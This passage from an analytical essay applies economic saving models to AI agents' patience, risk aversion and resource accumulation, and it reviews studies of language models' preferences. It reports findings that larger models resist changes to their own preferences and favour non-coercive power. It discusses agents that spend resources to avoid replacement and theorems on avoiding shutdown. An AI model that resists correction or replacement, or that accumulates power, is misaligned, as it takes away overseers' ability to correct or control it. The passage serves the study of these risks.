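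- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the reward for waiting and the length of the wait. For most models, the estimated chance of waiting did not rise and fall with them in the expected way.

Mazyaki and colleagues' estimates of the discount factor β range from 0.62 to 0.95, the lowest and highest values their questions could produce. If the top value comes from their example of 19 cents now against 20 cents in four weeks, it is equivalent to about 0.51 a year. Such a test could not distinguish a β of 0.90 from one of 0.99, and at a 4% return, whether wealth has a limit depends on that difference.

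### What the answers show about conduct

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) had models accept or reject a series of job offers and inferred a discount factor from their decisions, since a patient worker turns down more offers while waiting for a better one. This task is closer to actual behavior than a single question is, but the models' decisions were harder to reconcile with any stable preference than their decisions in simpler tasks.

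Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that language models' preferences, as estimated from standard tests, did not consistently predict their choices in games. They gave three language models 15 sets of test questions and had them play three games in which private gain conflicted with a common interest. A model of behaviour fitted to one game had some success in predicting choices in the others.

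Their test questions concerned money for others, inequality and the environment, so the mismatch isn't direct evidence about patience. Their games lasted at most five rounds. They estimated a discount factor for those rounds, but it raises the same difficulty as any factor per step. None of these experiments gave a model its own resources to invest and spend over several years, which is what the saving problem describes.

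A developer may also be able to choose an agent's patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the internal activity of one small model while it was answering, which raised its odds of giving a long-term rather than a short-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that further training can give a model a specified attitude to risk.

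### How quickly do extra resources lose value?

The evidence on γ comes from choices between a gamble and a certain sum. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a gamble with equal chances of paying half or one and a half times a given amount, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. They found the certain sum that each model regarded as equally good. The last column below gives the γ that the $10 million result implies for an agent with power utility and no other wealth.

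| Model | Reduction accepted for certainty, at $10 | At $10 million | Implied γ at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 1.9 |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the average payoff, which corresponds to a γ of at most 0.3. Successive generations of OpenAI's models came closer to choosing whichever option paid more on average.

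Some models also take more risks for themselves than for people. In a version with tokens instead of dollars, Kimi K3 valued a gamble worth 10 on average at 9.6 when the tokens were its own and at 7.8 when they belonged to a person. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in both cases.

Power utility would give the same percentage reduction at every stake. Here the reduction rises with the stakes, so relative risk aversion may rise too, or the models may be answering as if someone has other wealth. If they are, the γ values in the table are too low. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what agents do in practice.

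Other evidence points to a higher γ. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how much models value different quantities of the same thing, such as lives saved, and found that a logarithm (γ = 1) often fitted very well. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that all the models it tested were risk averse. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk averse. An agent's γ therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it.

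### Income, growth and replacement

The next table applies the conditions to five agents that do care about later years, all with γ = 2, a return of 4% and only temporary income shocks. The third column allows for the chance that the agent is replaced.

| β | Pay and yearly chance of replacement | βR | Level of resources | Ratio to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Constant pay, no replacement | 1.030 | No limit, 1.5% a year | No limit |
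| 0.99 | Pay grows by 10%, no replacement | 1.030 | No limit, 10% a year | Has a target |
| 0.90 | Pay falls by 8%, no replacement | 0.936 | Has a ceiling | No limit |
| 0.99 | Constant pay, 2% | 1.009 | No limit, 0.4% a year | No limit |
| 0.99 | Constant pay, 5% | 0.978 | Has a ceiling | Has a target |

The agent in the second row is growth impatient and has a target ratio, but its resources still double about every seven years, compared with 47 years for the agent in the first row. A finite ratio to its own income does little to limit how much an agent may come to control when that income grows fast. But if the whole economy also grew by 10%, the agent's share of it would stay constant.

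Falling pay produces the opposite combination. Pay could fall if many copies of similar agents compete for the same work. The agent in the third row runs down its wealth by about 3% a year, but its pay shrinks faster, so its ratio of wealth to pay rises without limit. By this measure, it is accumulating without bound.

An agent might also have no income other than its returns. It would then have no income risk to save against, so its wealth would stay constant when βR equals one, as it does for a saver whose income has become certain.

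### How often people replace the agent

If an agent places no value on what happens after it is replaced, replacement affects it the way death affects a saver. A yearly chance of replacement above 1 − 1/R (3.8% at a 4% return) therefore puts a ceiling on its wealth. Developers may well replace AI systems much more often than that. The table assumes β = 1, constant average pay and a constant risk of replacement.

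| Average time until replacement | Yearly chance of replacement | Return above which wealth has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% | 172% |
| 2 years | 39% | 65% |
| 5 years | 18% | 22% |
| 10 years | 10% | 11% |
| 25 years | 4% | 4% |

An agent that expects to last a year would need to nearly triple its money every year to accumulate wealth without bound. This assumes that the agent doesn't care about its successor. If the successor will inherit its resources and pursue the same goal, the agent has no reason to discount the future because it expects to be replaced.

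A successor that only probably shares the agent's goal is an intermediate case. Suppose the agent lasts a year on average, the return is 4% and β is one. Its wealth then grows without bound if the chance that a successor both inherits its resources and shares its goal is above about 94%. At 90%, replacement is equivalent to a 6.3% yearly risk of losing everything, and wealth is bounded. The agent's β matters less here than how reliably its goals and property pass from one version to the next.

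Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different models became more alike as the models grew larger, and suggested overlapping training data as the cause. This is indirect evidence about the agents' goals, but two agents can have similar preferences over a list of outcomes without sharing a goal, since each can want resources for itself.

They also found that larger AI models were less willing to accept changes to their own preferences. They measured this by asking the models to evaluate descriptions of futures in which their preferences had reversed. An agent unwilling to accept such changes could spend resources on making its replacement less likely or its successor more similar to itself. The chance of replacement would then depend partly on the agent's wealth, whereas the saving models treat it as fixed.

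### When utility is nearly linear

GPT-5.6 Sol's choices at $10 million imply a γ of 0.6. With that γ and a 4% return, return impatience requires β to be below 0.984. An agent with the same γ but a β of 0.99 and an endless future would postpone its spending forever, unless something outside its preferences, such as a deadline or an instruction from its owner, made it spend. With 50 years left, it would spend about 1.5% of its resources in the first year, and with 500 years left, about 0.009%.

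Near-linear utility makes the agent respond strongly to whether βR is above or below one, but it doesn't cause accumulation by itself. At β = 0.95 and R = 1.04, an agent with γ = 0.1 runs down its wealth by 11% a year, compared with 0.6% for one with γ = 2. With γ = 0.1 and the same R, the agent has a best plan and its wealth grows without limit only if β is between 0.962 and 0.965. With a lower β it spends quickly, and with a higher β it postpones spending forever.

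Even a patient agent has no reason to accumulate more than its task needs if the task has an end point. An agent booking a flight, for example, gains nothing from more resources once it has the ticket. It resembles a satiated saver.

### When resources count for themselves

Some agents may have a goal that rewards holding resources. A trading program that is rewarded for its account balance gains nothing from consumption, so it leaves everything invested whatever its β. Its wealth grows at the full return, minus costs, for as long as it runs.

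If an agent values wealth itself as well as consumption, and the marginal utility of wealth falls more slowly than that of consumption, its wealth can grow without bound even when βR is below one. Limiting the agent's patience therefore does not ensure that its wealth stays bounded.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for a preference of this kind. They scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI system and compared the scores with the models' measured preferences. Models of all sizes tended to favour outcomes that gave them non-coercive power. For coercive power, the correlation was increasingly negative in larger models, with some exceptions. These correlations don't show whether the models valued power for its own sake or for what it would let them do, and the two motives have different consequences in the saving problem.

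### A high limit and slow growth

Even an agent on the bounded side can have a high wealth target. Suppose an agent in Carroll and Toche's model has β = 0.95, γ = 2, a 4% return and constant pay. Each year it has a 20% chance of permanently losing its income, perhaps to a cheaper competitor, and having to live on its savings. Its target is about 142 years of pay. At $100,000 a year, that is about $14 million, and a thousand such agents would together aim for about $14 billion.

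This agent would need about 48 years to reach the target even if it saved all its pay. With a 20% yearly chance of losing its income, it would almost certainly stop earning long before then. Over the first decades, it would behave much like an agent with no target.

Unbounded growth can also be slow. For the agent with β = 0.99, constant pay and no replacement, raising β to one increases the yearly growth of wealth only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Raising R to 1.30 instead increases it to 13.4%, so wealth doubles every five and a half years. Patience helps determine whether an agent's wealth has a limit, but the speed of growth depends much more on the return. A return of 30% would be hard to sustain if agents held a large share of all wealth.

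### Does patience lead to seeking power?

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with widely differing goals would have reason to acquire resources, because resources help achieve almost any goal. Philosophers call this kind of claim instrumental convergence. Patience strengthens the argument, since a more patient agent gives more weight to the later benefits of what it acquires.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues turned this into theorems about an agent that moves between the states of a simple world and receives a reward in each. A state gives more power if an agent starting there can do better on average across many possible reward functions. They proved that when the discount factor is one, the best plan for most reward functions avoids states the agent can't leave, such as shutdown. They also showed that an action that seeks power at a discount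 factor of one still does so at discount factors close enough to one. They left open how often agents with those discount factors would choose such an action.

The longer the benefits take to arrive, the closer to 1 an agent's discount factor must be for waiting to be worthwhile. Suppose an agent can either choose at once between two permanent positions or wait without reward and then choose among nine. If the value of each position is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the better of two is worth 0.67 on average and the best of nine 0.90. Waiting one step is worthwhile on average if the discount factor is above 0.74. The threshold rises to 0.970 for a ten-step wait and 0.997 for a hundred-step wait. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly suggests that impatient agents may tend to gather short-term power and patient ones long-term power.

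In Turner's theorems, patience matters because some positions keep more options open, and resources earn no separate return. In the saving problem, patience leads to growing wealth only if the return is high enough. An agent with β = 0.99 whose resources lose 2% of their value each year has a βR of 0.97, so its wealth has a ceiling. An agent with β = 0.70 accumulates without limit if it can earn 50% a year, because its βR is then 1.05.

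The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that power-seeking theorems support the larger worry. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) sets out five challenges to them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the case for AI agents disempowering humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. The saving theorems don't establish one either. A saver's wealth goes to infinity through income and a market return, and nothing in the model gives her a reason to take anything from others. Whether a patient agent would take from others depends on the methods open to it and on how people would respond.

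In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the instrumental convergence thesis by asking which choices rational agents would favour if their desires were random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving one's present desires. Neither is a bias towards acquiring resources as such, although wealth reduces a saver's exposure to chance. The second bias matters here because an agent that succeeds in passing on its desires to its replacement no longer has to discount for being replaced.

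Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim that power is useful for many goals contains some truth but may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. The saving problem avoids this difficulty by assuming that wealth is a single number and that more of it is never worse. For an AI agent, more wealth could be worse if people respond by shutting it down. Suppose an agent with β = 0.99 and a 4% return faces a 2% yearly chance of replacement when its wealth is modest and a 5% chance when its wealth is large. Its βR, adjusted for the chance of replacement, would then fall from 1.009 to 0.978, and it would stop accumulating before its wealth became large or soon after.
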